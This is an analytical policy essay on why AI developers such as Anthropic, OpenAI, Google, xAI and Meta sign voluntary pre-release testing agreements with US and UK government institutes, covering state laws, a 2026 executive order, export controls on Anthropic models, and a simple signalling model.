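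No developer has said more plainly than OpenAI that it wanted something in return for testing. But OpenAI had signed its American agreement more than six months earlier without any promise of legal relief, so the hope of relief cannot fully explain why it signed. OpenAI didn't get that relief. California passed its frontier AI law that September, and New York and Illinois followed. By June 2026 OpenAI still wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier safety, but it now proposed to keep their main requirements, and it opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability.

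Some credit may already be available in Europe. Developers of general-purpose AI can voluntarily sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for serious risks, in addition to their own tests. They don't need independent evaluators if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if they have searched properly and found nobody suitable.

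To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk and in testing models, secure systems, and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets it sees. It must not depend on the developer for money, operations or management. UK AISI and CAISI appear to meet these conditions, though the section on external evaluation does not mention government bodies. An earlier draft gave the EU's AI Office as an example of an independent tester, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*.

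So a government test could probably count, but a developer might struggle to rely on it alone:

- The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and both institutes complained of limited time in their joint tests of 2024.
- It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber-attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. CAISI's stated priorities include cyber-attacks and some of the weapons, and UK AISI adds loss of control, so the developer would probably need someone else to test for manipulation.
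- Signatories must give the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain whether the findings influenced the release. A one-sentence summary of a classified American test would tell the AI Office very little.

American state laws offer less. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer can put this summary in a system card and mention a CAISI test there, but one that used no outside evaluators can apparently comply by saying so.

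The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same disclosure rule and adds an annual independent audit from 2028. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the audit covers whether the company has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks. An auditor might use a government test report as evidence, but would still need to check whether the company followed its own procedures.

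All three states let developers meet some state duties by complying with equivalent federal rules. In California and New York, this covers only the reporting of safety incidents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Illinois would accept a federal regime for more of its requirements, but only if that regime also requires independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A voluntary agreement with CAISI does not meet that condition. Future laws may give developers legal credit for private audits rather than for agreements with CAISI. DLA Piper describes a draft bill in Congress under which the federal government would license private organisations to audit developers, and Virginia is studying a similar idea.

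### Why OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, asked Congress in its June 2026 proposals to make the center permanent, fund it properly, let it hire quickly at competitive salaries and give it access to classified computers.

Once CAISI had the staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but would have no power "to approve or block deployments". If it missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly urged lawmakers that week to reject pre-release approvals and fund testing at the Commerce Department instead, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026).

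OpenAI may value the service and want it to improve. Much of what it asked for would make CAISI a more demanding tester. Specialists with classified computers would find more problems, and a company that only wanted to name a government tester in its system cards would have little reason to use its political influence to get them. CAISI is also short of staff. At a House hearing, Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, asked whether it had adequate resources. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios replied that the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported.

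The other reading is that OpenAI would rather have a body without powers than a regulator. The company has said most of this openly. Its newsletter promoting the plan, *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority*, states that the goal is not a regulator that approves or blocks releases. A well-funded testing center gives lawmakers something to support when voters are worried about AI, and it leaves the launch decision with the company. The plan would also replace several sets of state rules with one federal system and make rivals bear a testing burden that OpenAI already accepts.

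OpenAI's position in September 2026 makes it harder to believe the crudest form of the second reading, that the company wants to avoid binding rules altogether. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, including evaluation "gates" before deployment. *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (CBS News) reports that it also supported a measure that would require outside reviews. But a "gate" could require a model to pass an evaluation or, as in the June plan, only to undergo one.

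Both readings are probably partly right, since a company can want skilled testers and also want to keep the final decision. OpenAI's support for letting CAISI delay a launch would be the real test, and its June proposals ruled out giving CAISI that power.

### When signing tells outsiders something

Signing a testing agreement can improve a developer's reputation only if outsiders learn something about the developer from it. Economists would call signing a signal. A signal works when the burden of sending it is acceptable to those who have the quality it is meant to show, but too great for those who don't.

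Suppose that half of all developers are careful and half are careless, and outsiders cannot tell which are which. A careful developer loses 2 by being tested, mainly in engineers' time, while a careless one loses 6, because testers find more that needs fixing and the launch is delayed. Outsiders' trust is worth 4 to a developer they are sure is careful, and 2 to one they think is equally likely to be careful or careless. They assume that any developer that refuses testing is careless, and give it no trust.

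If there is no penalty for refusing, a careful developer gains 4 − 2 = 2 by signing. A careless one would lose 2 (4 − 6 = −2), so it doesn't sign. Because only careful developers sign, outsiders are right to trust those that do fully.

Now suppose the government adds a penalty of 5 for refusing, perhaps by making it harder to win contracts. A careless developer would rather sign than accept the penalty. Once both kinds of developer have signed, outsiders can no longer use a signature to tell them apart, so trust in any signer falls to 2.

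| | Trust in a signer | Careful: sign or refuse | Careless: sign or refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4 | 2 or 0 | −2 or 0 |
| Penalty of 5 | 2 | 0 or −5 | −4 or −5 |

Careless developers still stay out if the penalty is below 2, and they all sign if it is above 4. Between those values, some of them sign. With a penalty of 3, for example, a third of careless developers sign, and trust in signers settles at 3.

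The larger penalty hurts careful developers even though they never incur it, because it reduces their gain from signing from 2 to 0. The government may still prefer the larger penalty because it allows testing of the careless developers' models, which the government most needs to see. But because careless developers now sign too, the government cannot cite the number of signatories as proof that the industry is careful. It should therefore choose the larger penalty if it wants to test every developer's models, and the smaller one if it wants a signature to show that a developer is careful.

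The numbers are invented, and the weakest assumption is that testing costs careless developers so much more than careful ones. That is true if they have to fix what the testers find, but the voluntary agreements don't require this, as the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed. If a careless developer can ignore the findings, its cost might be 3 instead of 6. It would then gain from signing with no penalty, and careless developers would keep joining until trust in signers had fallen to 3.

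### Tests without a pass mark

The main objection to these agreements is that they can give developers credibility they have not earned. The tests have no pass mark, so a company can truthfully announce that a government tested its model before release whether the testers found nothing, found a serious flaw that the company fixed, or found one that it left in place. Many readers will take the announcement to mean that the government thinks the model is safe. The two institutes warned against that conclusion in their report on o1, but fewer people read a technical report than a company's launch announcement.

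The law is only a weak check on what developers say about government testing. California and Illinois both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and Illinois can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company would take a real legal risk by claiming that UK AISI had certified its model, but probably not by writing "UK AISI tested this model", because that statement is true whatever the institute found. The American center's decision to stop publishing its research makes such claims harder to check. ABC News reports that some critics fear the center could soften its findings in deference to the industry.

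Defenders of the tests can reply that showing a model to the government is useful even without a verdict. NIST describes the agreements as a way to give officials a clear understanding of AI's capabilities and the state of international competition. If officials learn in March that a model due out in May can break into company networks, they can warn hospitals and banks, prepare their own defences or put pressure on the developer. Officials may also have legal powers that the testers lack. A simple pass could even do harm if it led people to stop looking for problems, and nobody yet knows where to set the pass mark for a new kind of model.

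That is a good defence of testing, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Officials get the information and the developer gets the public credit. The public has to trust that officials will act on what they learn. Publishing the results would do more to address this problem than a pass mark would. OpenAI's own June proposals would require developers to disclose what CAISI found and how they responded. A company that had ignored a serious warning would then have to admit it, which would make testing riskier for careless developers without giving anyone a veto.

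Until then, a developer's standing with officials rests on better evidence than its standing with the public. In the Fable 5 case, the officials deciding whether to lift the restrictions could ask CAISI what it had tested and how hard it had tried, while Anthropic's customers had to rely on the company's summary of CAISI's opinion.

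## The view that developers sign because refusing is costly

On this view, a developer signs a testing agreement mainly to avoid worse treatment from the government. Officials can reward a developer that cooperates, but they can also punish one that refuses by buying from a competitor, asking Congress for harsher rules or using legal powers unrelated to testing.

Fear is a reason to sign only if signing makes the bad treatment less likely. Suppose that a government restriction would cost a developer H, and that the chance of one is q_out if the developer stays out and q_in if it joins. Staying out then has an extra expected cost of

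P = (q_out − q_in) × H

and joining is worthwhile if B − S + P is greater than C, where B − S is the exclusive part of the benefit and C is the burden of being tested. Take H as 100, C as 6 and B − S as 3. If cooperation cuts the chance of a restriction from 10% to 2%, P is 8 and the developer should sign. If cooperation only cuts it to 8%, P is 2 and the developer should stay out. The numbers are invented, but they show why a frightening government is not enough. A developer that expects the same treatment either way gains no protection by cooperating.

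### The reporting duty of 2023

The American agreements of August 2024 were voluntary, but the government already had some compulsory powers over the companies that signed them. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The order required companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or intended to train, very large models with possible military uses, and to report how they protected those models from theft and what their own safety tests had found. It provisionally set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations, and lower for models trained mainly on biological data. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when the Biden administration ended.

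The duty covered only a company's own tests. A developer that refused to sign a testing agreement would not have broken any rule and would still have had to file its reports. The duty probably made signing easier to accept, since a company that already had to disclose its results gave up less secrecy by letting the institute test its models. It also showed developers that the government could demand information and might later demand more.

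The duty ended when President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped working with the testers.

### Mythos and the order that Trump shelved

Pressure returned in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The announcement alarmed both Washington and Silicon Valley, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched the model's capabilities, so officials could not treat the problem as Anthropic's alone.

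By early May, the White House had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its plans. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* relayed a New York Times report that the options included a formal government review of new models before release. Some officials preferred giving the government first access but no power to block releases. Axios wrote that the labs saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". This is the most direct published support for the idea that developers cooperate out of fear, but it is Axios' summary of talks with unnamed company sources. The same sources also cited a less defensive motive, getting security tools to cybersecurity teams faster. CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that same week.

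The White House then planned to sign an executive order in late May and invited AI executives to the ceremony, but cancelled at short notice. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as something "doomers" wanted. Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines, although the draft ruled out mandatory licensing.

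Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main change Lennett identifies is a cut in the government's early access period from up to 90 days to up to 30.

Tougher rules were a real threat that spring, but the industry could successfully oppose them. Musk's xAI had signed its testing agreement only weeks before Musk reportedly lobbied against the order. Signing was compatible with lobbying, because a company that has agreed to voluntary testing can argue that the government doesn't need anything stronger.

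### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a system for models with advanced cyber capabilities. It describes the system in a few paragraphs.

The agencies must first develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measure how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and others. NIST has only a consulting role. Agencies can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will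 be covered.

The agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

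The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, not to the public. If a developer planned to give its partners a model on 1 September, the government could have it from 2 August. The public would get it after a partner stage whose length the order does not specify, so a developer racing competitors could lose more than a month. The order calls for confidentiality and intellectual property protections during the government's access, but it also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the United States. A developer worried about leaks would need those protections in a separate contract.

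No one has to take part. Section 3(c) provides that "nothing in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, so officials can't use the testing framework as the legal basis for a licensing system. But the clause applies only to that section, and officials keep their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. A developer could decline the framework and still face a restriction under an export or procurement law.

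Lawyers advising developers soon noted that companies might feel pressure to take part even though participation is voluntary. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, observe that the order has no penalty for staying out, but warn that a company that does so may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity help or being chosen as a trusted partner. Ropes & Gray expects informal pressure on holdouts as their peers join, because voluntary standards with broad support tend to become expected. These forecasts predate the framework and come from firms that sell advice on such risks. Lennett records opposite complaints about the order. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called its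 voluntarism a "fiction".

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different law to tell Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this included foreigners inside the United States, even the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit suing for government records, the company had 90 minutes to comply. The Associated Press (2026) called the controls the most significant step the US government had yet taken to restrict access to advanced AI.

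The government did not publish the letter. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the letter required Anthropic to get US approval before foreign nationals could use the models.

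The legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under a related rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which would explain why the letter covered Anthropic's own staff.

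Rozenshtein considers this legal theory plausible on its face but sees a weakness. A customer who types a question into Claude never receives the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, and export controls have not traditionally applied to software that foreigners use remotely. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* adds that the power to send these letters concerns activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and that the Commerce Department had never used it so broadly. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The controls ended within weeks, so that case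 may never settle the question.

Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about what had led to the letter. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness Amazon had found or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. If Sacks is right, Anthropic suffered for refusing a specific request about a released product, whereas Anthropic's account implies that it had little chance to comply. Under either account, the company did not suffer for refusing to let the government test its models.

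The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Bloomberg News that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that certain trusted partners could have access to Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. They had lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

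The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic listed them when it announced the models' return. It promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work beside government evaluators, and provide a large amount of computing power for testing and research. It also promised to tell officials about serious jailbreaks, show them its misuse reports before publication, join the government's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and help develop a voluntary industry standard.

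Some of this continued earlier work, and Anthropic described it as a deeper partnership, not a concession. Still, after losing its two best products for more than two weeks, Anthropic offered the government much more than the public description of its 2024 agreement had mentioned. This is good evidence that pressure can deepen cooperation, but weaker evidence that it makes companies sign in the first place, since Anthropic had signed almost two years earlier.

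OpenAI seems to have adjusted without receiving a public order. Protect Democracy alleges that in late June the company privately agreed with the government to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also described OpenAI as having been "allowed" to begin a limited launch, although the company legally needed no permission. OpenAI may have had its own safety reasons for a cautious launch. But if it thought the government could do to it what it had just done to Anthropic, a private agreement was much less damaging than an 18-day shutdown.

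Both companies disliked this case-by-case approach and pressed the administration to set out a fixed process for reviewing new models, according to Axios. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent and fair statute. A developer in this position might join a testing framework mainly for predictability, because thirty days of government access is a burden it can plan for.

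### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies finished the framework by the order's deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House presented it to leading AI companies, including those three, Meta and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. It is unclear whether they signed anything or only said they supported it.

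The White House had no plans to publish the framework, Forlini (2026) reported on the day of the meeting. An official conceded that it was unclassified but said the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" it. Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, sued on 1 September, and agreed with the government that month on the release of documents. The government then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

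The Office of the National Cyber Director refused in a letter of 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and its index, which Protect Democracy posted online. The government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, including the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Its grounds for withholding the framework included the exemption for national security secrets, which protects only properly classified material. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, though officials may have classified the document later, or parts of it may have been classified all along. The text was still secret in early November 2026.

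Of the 30 records in the index, 28 are messages to AI labs, nearly all of them emails, naming the trusted partners that the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government says it drew those names from confidential customer lists submitted to it. The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were already clearing some labs' early customers five weeks before the framework was finished. Officials probably started because of the June crisis, since the first message is dated the day before Anthropic got permission to restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations.

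This gives the government influence over a lab's business. A bank or software company that wants the best model for finding flaws in its own systems may have to wait until officials approve it. The government's legal power to require approval is doubtful, and the index lists only one record about it, a draft of the executive order that includes discussion with government lawyers. A lab that wants to serve those customers quickly may still decide not to challenge that power.

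Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how much joining would protect a developer. If the framework promises participants that the government will raise concerns privately and allow time for repairs before restricting a model, joining reduces the risk of another sudden shutdown. Without that promise, a participant is about as exposed as Anthropic was in June. The companies at the August meeting may know whether the framework includes such a promise.

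### Whether cooperation bought Anthropic goodwill

The government restricted Fable 5 even though Anthropic had been one of the industry's most cooperative developers, which suggests that cooperation does not reliably protect developers from bad treatment. Anthropic signed one of the first two American testing agreements. For about ten weeks before the end of June 2026, it worked with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies on the approach behind the executive order. In the weeks before the launch, it also let the US government and UK AISI attack Fable 5's own safeguards, so American testers had tested more than the less protected Mythos.

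Anthropic was already in conflict with another part of the government. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that marks a supplier as a danger to military systems and in practice blacklisted Anthropic. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. A month earlier, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

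The designation had nothing to do with testing. Anthropic had given the government access to its models but refused to let the military use them without restrictions, and granting access did not visibly help it in that dispute. When the export controls came in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, and Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

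A defender of cooperation could point to later events. By early May, the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation and adopt new Anthropic models. In June, CAISI could test Fable 5's old and new safeguards quickly because it already knew the company and its systems, and the restrictions ended in under three weeks. A developer that had never worked with the government might have waited much longer.

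But the quick recovery has other explanations. Agencies wanted Anthropic's models because they were among the best available for cyber work. The administration also had its own reason to end the June dispute because, as Rozenshtein argued at the time, a long ban on a leading American model could have damaged confidence in the whole industry. After the controls ended, Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described relations between the company and the administration as a "fragile truce", which does not suggest that the company had built up much goodwill.

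Different parts of the US government can also act independently. A testing agreement puts a developer on good terms with CAISI, which cannot restrict anything, while the Pentagon, the export control officials and the White House can all act without consulting CAISI. Anthropic's case suggests that cooperation helps a company get out of trouble more than it helps the company avoid it. In the earlier formula, this benefit mostly reduces H, the size of the loss, and has little effect on q_in, the chance of suffering it.

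Anthropic's experience alone can't settle this, because the company may have had unusually bad relations with this administration, and other developers may expect cooperation to work better for them. OpenAI signed its first agreement on the same day as Anthropic and avoided both a designation and a public export order. Both companies had accepted testing, so testing can't explain the difference.

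### Agreements older than the pressure

The timing of the first agreements is the biggest problem for the view that developers sign out of fear. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, before Mythos, Executive Order 14409 or any precedent for switching off a commercial model with an export letter. Developers did face some pressure, since the Biden White House had obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers in 2023 to test their models before release, and the reporting duty was in force. But neither required a company to sign, and several large competitors did not.

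The period after Biden's order ended provides even stronger evidence against this view. For about 15 months, from January 2025 until the alarm over Mythos in April 2026, the federal government had dropped the reporting duty and showed little interest in adding a new one. About three weeks after the rescission, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". If Anthropic and OpenAI had been cooperating mainly because they feared Washington, they would likely have done less during this period. Instead, they did some of their most intensive work with CAISI and UK AISI in the summer of 2025.

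In those months, both companies faced pressure from state legislatures considering their own AI laws as well as from Washington. They may also have expected a future administration to take safety more seriously, and leaving an agreement draws more attention than never joining one. None of this explains why they would give testers design documents and weekly meetings when they could have appeared cooperative by doing the minimum.

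Fear explains British testing even less well. Developers gave UK AISI early access even though the UK government cannot compel them to and has never switched off a leading American model. American pressure may even have reduced British testing, if it is the reason UK AISI did not see Mythos 5.1 before its release.

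## Why some developers signed early, some late and some not at all

NIST announced its agreements with developers in two batches, in August 2024 and May 2026, and Meta was in neither. The three explanations imply different orders of signing, so comparing the companies gives some idea of which one fits.

If developers sign because the tests are useful, those with the most dangerous models should sign first, since they have the most to learn. But the tests are also more useful to a company with few security staff than to one that can hire its own testers. If developers sign mainly to improve their standing, the early signers should be companies whose customers buy partly on trust, such as those that sell to banks and government departments, while companies that earn their money from advertising can wait. If developers sign mainly because of pressure, signatures should follow threats, and a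 company that can get a threat withdrawn some other way should sign late or never.

The date a developer signed is only a rough guide to when it decided to cooperate. Negotiations can take months, and a developer can let a government test its models without a published agreement, as Anthropic did in Britain.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024

Capability alone doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI signed in the summer of 2024 and Google and Meta didn't. Like the two signatories, Google had some of the most capable models in the world, and in July Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the strongest models that anyone could download. The dangers were also fairly modest at the time. When the two institutes tested Claude that autumn, it solved about a third of a set of public hacking challenges. If the tests were useful to developers in 2024, it was mainly as practice for testing more dangerous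 future models.

Standing is a better explanation, though it applies differently to each company. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company presented itself to customers and recruits as the careful lab. Its leaders may also have believed that governments should test powerful models. None of the three explanations includes that motive, but outsiders would find it hard to tell from a wish for a good reputation.

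OpenAI needed to repair its reputation on safety. In May 2024 the two leaders of its team on controlling smarter-than-human AI resigned, and one of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. In July five senators wrote to Sam Altman asking about the company's safety practices, including whether it would let government agencies test its next major model before release. About ten days later, Altman announced that OpenAI was working on an early access agreement with the US institute. The talks had probably begun before the letter arrived, so the senators may have influenced the announcement more than the decision.

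Developers also faced the prospect of state regulation in California. On 28 August, the day before NIST announced the two agreements, the state Assembly passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and outside audits for the largest models. OpenAI had come out against the bill a week earlier, arguing that such rules should be federal, and Altman welcomed the testing agreement by saying it was important for this to happen at the national level. The agreement therefore supported OpenAI's case for federal regulation. Anthropic had told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, yet it signed at the same time and, as far as anyone can tell, on the same terms. Both companies continued to take part in the testing after the governor vetoed the bill a month later.

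### Google in London and in Washington

Google signed late in the United States, but it can't have objected to government testing as such. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, had by its own account worked with UK AISI since 2023, more than two years before it signed with CAISI.

A public dispute arose in 2025 over how much the British government saw of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and when. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers had promised to be open about how they assess serious risks and to explain what part, if any, governments play in the assessments. Google launched the model in March 2025, calling it experimental, without the model card that normally describes a new model's safety tests, and published a short one about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that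 accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul promise.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI was among the outside testers that had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. Google did not say whether the institute had tested the model before launch or only afterward. It could truthfully cite its relationship with the institute in either case.

Four months later, Google DeepMind signed its research memorandum with UK AISI. Embarrassment may have contributed to the decision, but the memorandum came with a much wider partnership with the British government, which Google had other reasons to want. If Google signed partly to repair its reputation, it had to satisfy lawmakers and campaigners rather than customers, since there is no sign that customers stopped using Gemini over a missing model card.

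Google's behaviour since it signed its US agreement suggests that it is comfortable with testing. In July, it gave the US government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Fear may have played some part, because the government had forced Anthropic to switch off two models weeks earlier. But Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis was also promoting a national body that would test advanced models before their wide release, which went further than anything Google was being threatened with.

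### The signatures of May 2026

Google, Microsoft and xAI signed during the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview. In the last week of April, the White House's cyber office met once with technology and cybersecurity companies and once with trade groups to discuss security concerns about such models. Officials were also discussing a plan to put the Pentagon in charge of safety tests for AI that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). On Monday 4 May, the New York Times reported that an executive order on testing was under consideration. NIST announced the three agreements the next day. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described them as part of a sharp change in the administration's approach.

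This is weaker evidence that threats prompt developers to sign than it first appears. Three large companies could not have negotiated agreements with a federal agency overnight, so the talks must have started before the Times story. If they took more than about four weeks, they also started before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Microsoft and xAI signed even though Axios did not name them among the companies briefed on the early plans.

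Sources disagree about whether the three agreements were new. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) refers to a "renegotiated deal" with the three companies. NIST calls the agreements new and mentions renegotiation only for its earlier partnerships, so Nextgov/FCW has probably mixed up the two groups. If it hasn't, at least one of the three companies was cooperating earlier than the public record shows, and the timing is even weaker evidence.

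Microsoft explained its agreement in terms of standing, saying that the partnership was needed to build trust and confidence in advanced AI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Microsoft sells software and computing to large companies and governments, so the explanation fits its business, though almost any company would give it. If usefulness were the only incentive, Microsoft should have been one of the last to sign, because it is better known for selling OpenAI's models than its own. According to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, on the trade site Knowledge Hub Media, Microsoft has also signed an agreement with UK AISI, which is consistent with wanting customers' trust on both sides of the Atlantic.

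xAI is harder to place. Careful testing has never been its selling point, and within weeks of the agreement Elon Musk was lobbying against the executive order. Semafor reported that he and others succeeded by appealing to officials in the vice president's office and the National Economic Council who wanted AI development to go faster. OpenAI supported the same order, according to Semafor's source. So two companies with similar testing agreements took opposite sides when the government considered going further, and the signature alone would not have told anyone which side either would take. xAI probably signed because it cost little and helped the case against anything stronger.

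### Meta

In late June 2026, *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (Mickle, Tan and Frenkel) reported that Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement to share its models for review. The article's sources were four people familiar with a confidential request the administration had emailed to Meta. Whether Meta was the only one depends on which developers count as major, since Amazon also builds its own models and appears in neither of NIST's announcements.

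Meta's spokesman, Francis Brennan, said the company was "working through the details" and hoped to sign an agreement soon. A Commerce Department spokesman said that CAISI talked to companies about voluntary agreements all the time and that the story was "not unusual". The sources thought it unclear whether the two sides would agree, and none of them described the clauses in dispute. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Meta had not publicly confirmed what the emails contained.

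Meta had probably not signed an agreement by early December 2026. Neither Meta nor the Commerce Department had announced one, although NIST had issued press releases about the other five companies and the department would have had good reason to publicise the last agreement. They may still have signed one without announcing it.

Meta has since joined other arrangements, so "holdout" is a less accurate label than it was in June. It agreed to the new testing framework at the White House meeting in August, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, and a text on the AI Now Institute's website lists it as a participant. Officials have not confirmed this. In late August the deputy director of the National Security Agency, which has a leading role in the framework, would not say which companies were participating, according to DiMolfetta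 (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. In December Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and SpaceX set dates for new safety measures under an accord with the White House, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Under the August framework, several agencies examine closed models that pass a secret threshold. Meta could take part for years without submitting a model if none of its models passed the threshold, or it could submit one without ever signing a contract with CAISI.

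Meta's release strategy explains its absence less well than it once did. Until 2026 the company published the weights of its main Llama models, so any government could download them on the day of release. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's open-source strategy. In July Meta began selling outside developers access to version 1.1, which made its business look much more like those of the companies that signed.

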